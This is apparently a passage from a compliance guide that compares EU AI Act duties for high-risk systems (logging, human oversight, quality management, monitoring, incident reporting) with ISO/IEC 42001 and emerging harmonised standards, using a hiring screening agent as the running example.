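| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

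The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Those sections contain the articles on logging, oversight, quality management and deployers. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, are in Chapter IX, so they appear to have applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed. The most likely reading is that both articles have little practical effect until the new dates, although a provider whose system had seriously harmed someone would be unwise to rely on this reading without legal advice.

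Under the Act's original text, most systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider that keeps correcting its agent may soon lose the exemption.

### Logs and retention

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system in use and check it after its release. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

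ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum retention period, so the six-month minimum is an addition. Still, six months can be too short for improving an agent. The retailer reviews corrective actions it closed more than six months ago to check whether the old causes have returned. If it deleted traces after six months, investigators could not compare a new error with the runs that produced the old one.

The Act doesn't explicitly require a review record. It requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that logging standards could include "user actions and decisions" among the minimum information for all systems. Such logs would record an override but not necessarily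 the reviewer's reason for it.

### Oversight by the provider and the deployer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) includes "prevention of automation bias" in its summary of these requirements. The Act's wording is weaker, since it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system. A training slide could arguably meet that requirement without helping anyone catch more errors. But the same article of the Act also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that knew its overseers missed most errors would have trouble defending its design.

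A right to reverse decisions is of little use if overseers don't see the decisions that need reversing. Recruiters who read only the 400 applications that the screening agent passes will never find a wrongful rejection. If they also read a random 100 of the 1,600 rejections and find three wrong, that suggests 48 wrongful rejections a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 136. The employer could delay rejection emails until recruiters have read the sample, then search the remaining rejections for the same errors while the jobs are still open.

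Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 already covers competence, but authority is only an example in the standard's guidance on human oversight, so the Act is stricter on authority. "Support" arguably includes enough time to read the applications.

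Deployers must also follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

The retailer reviews and corrects its refund agent itself, but the retailer and the supplier must both work on improving the purchased screening agent. The retailer's recruiters find the errors and only the supplier can change the model, so their contract should settle which records the supplier receives. A note reading "wrongly rejected" isn't enough to identify the cause, and a full trace contains the applicant's CV. The supplier might therefore get the relevant step and an anonymised extract.

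### Quality management and monitoring after release

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. It must cover testing before, during and after development, data and risk management, record-keeping, incident reports and staff responsibilities. Its scale can reflect the provider's size, but a small provider must still meet the Act's standard of protection.

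That system includes post-market monitoring under Article 72, which means checking a product after its release. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, throughout the AI system's lifetime to establish whether it still complies. Waiting for complaints wouldn't be enough, particularly for a screening agent, because rejected applicants rarely learn why.

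If a correction based on this monitoring is a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the system needs a new conformity assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or any change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. The supplier could reduce the need for new assessments by specifying from the start which kinds of correction it expects to make and which tests each must pass. Clearer instructions for reading employment dates might fit such a plan, but using the agent to choose employees for promotion would change its purpose.

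### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting job applicants because they had taken maternity leave could qualify, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, but misreading one applicant's graduation date rarely would.

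The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so the provider can report before it finishes investigating. A provider that waited would report far too late if its investigation took as long as the retailer's corrective action on furniture refunds, which took 61 days to close.

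After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. In the furniture case, staff removed the outdated pages on day 5. If the screening agent caused a serious incident, the supplier should instead preserve the exact version of the agent and its sources, have deployers stop using it, and inform the authorities before making changes.

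### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Standards make the Act's broad requirements more specific. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body develops at the Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

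That publication gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* explains that authorities must presume that a system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 to the extent that the standard covers them and the system conforms to it. Authorities can still challenge the presumption with evidence. Using these standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must itself show that its solution meets the law.

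An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't provide this presumption. CEN has adopted the standard, but it has not been cited in the Official Journal under the AI Act. JRC considered it "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though it thought new European standards could reuse some of its clauses. More fundamentally, the certificate covers an organisation's processes, while the presumption covers a particular AI system. Dhiman argues that certification and legal conformity can't substitute for each other.

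The certificate can still be useful evidence. Providers of hiring systems carry out the Act's conformity assessment themselves, so an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may be the only outsider who examines how a provider handles errors before something goes wrong.

### The organisation's objectives and people's rights

JRC's main objection was that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, whose impact assessment also covers individuals and societies. The more important difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets managers decide how much remaining risk to accept, while the Act doesn't let them accept a breach of applicants' rights on the applicants' behalf.

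If the retailer fills every vacancy from the 400 applications the screening agent passes, the 48 wrongful rejections cost it almost nothing, but a wrongly rejected applicant may have lost a year's income. An objective such as "fill each job within six weeks" would never reveal those rejections.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 reflects this difference in its definitions. It defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001's concept also includes customers' expectations. The severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends on how many people it affects, whether anyone can repair the harm, and whether those affected are under 18 or otherwise at disproportionate risk. The retailer could record severity in euros for most refunds, but a reviewer who recorded only that would leave out nearly all of these factors.

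### EN 18286 on quality management

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published its reference. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

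The standard is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, not for companies that only use a screening agent. Providers can add its requirements to an existing management system, and the 2025 draft includes an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

For human review, EN 18286 changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". The draft standard has no separate clause on human oversight. It lists oversight among the legal requirements for which a provider must choose and document a way to comply, whether through a harmonised standard, another standard or a solution of its own. A provider could therefore use ISO/IEC 42001 to inform its approach, but this would not give it the presumption of conformity. The draft's clauses on monitoring, changes, incidents and nonconformities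 cover what happens to reviewers' findings.

It is also unclear how far the presumption extends. CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, but the Commission's request links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. European Parliament Research describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the corresponding "requirements and obligations". Either way, a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that people can oversee its system effectively.

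### prEN 18229-3 on human oversight

The planned standard for that purpose is prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's public enquiry as running from August to 7 October 2026. The draft gives no presumption of conformity, and its requirements may change in response to comments. VDE's February article refers to EN 18229-1 instead, because the plan then was to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one part.

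DIN's contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The retailer's random sample would be retrospective review. Approval gates have no separate category, but might count as alert-triggered intervention because the software alerts a person before it pays. Other clauses cover how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and systems that act too fast for a person to intervene in real time.

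The draft treats testing for automation bias as a separate topic from awareness of it, which is a welcome step beyond the Act's wording. Planted errors would be an obvious way to test for it. The JRC had asked for criteria to test whether oversight works, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

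Another clause limits how much risk may remain when a provider relies on the deployer's oversight. That could stop a supplier from selling an inaccurate screening agent on the grounds that recruiters will catch its mistakes. Mechanisms to keep reviewers independent are covered only for remote biometric identification, although recruiters under pressure to fill jobs could need them too.

### ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight

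ISO/IEC 42105 is draft international guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle. It is meant for organisations of every type and went to a ballot in November 2025. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable.

The JRC's brief says that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, and publishing the final text wouldn't change that. The guidance may be more useful to the refund retailer, which needs practical advice on reviewing an agent and has no high-risk duties to meet.

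### Records that serve both

An organisation with a high-risk agent can keep one set of records for both ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. The table compares the duties in the standard with those the Act places on high-risk systems.

| Duty | What ISO/IEC 42001 asks | What the Act asks | Record that would serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use, if the organisation selects this control | Record events automatically and keep logs for at least six months (12, 19, 26) | Trace with times, versions and a deletion date |
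| Override | Guidance gives authority to override as an example of oversight | Let overseers disregard, override or reverse outputs (14) | Review record showing the original output, the decision and whether it took effect |
| Automation bias | No specific requirement | Enable overseers to remain aware of it (14) | Training record with results from planted errors |
| Overseers | Ensure competence and keep evidence | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support (26) | List of reviewers with their training, powers and caseload |
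| Management system | Set policies, objectives and processes, and choose controls | Document a quality system that ensures compliance with the Act (17) | Procedures with the matching clause and article beside each |
| Monitoring | Choose what to measure, how and when | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life (72) | Monthly report on error and detection rates, shared between deployer and provider |
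| Changes | Control planned changes and review unintended ones | Reassess conformity after a substantial modification (43) | Release record with test results and a reasoned decision on whether reassessment is necessary |
| Serious incidents | Correct nonconformities, and plan how to tell users about incidents if the organisation selects that control | Report to authorities, generally within 15 days (73) | Incident record with the time of discovery, the preserved version, the suspected cause and the date of the report |
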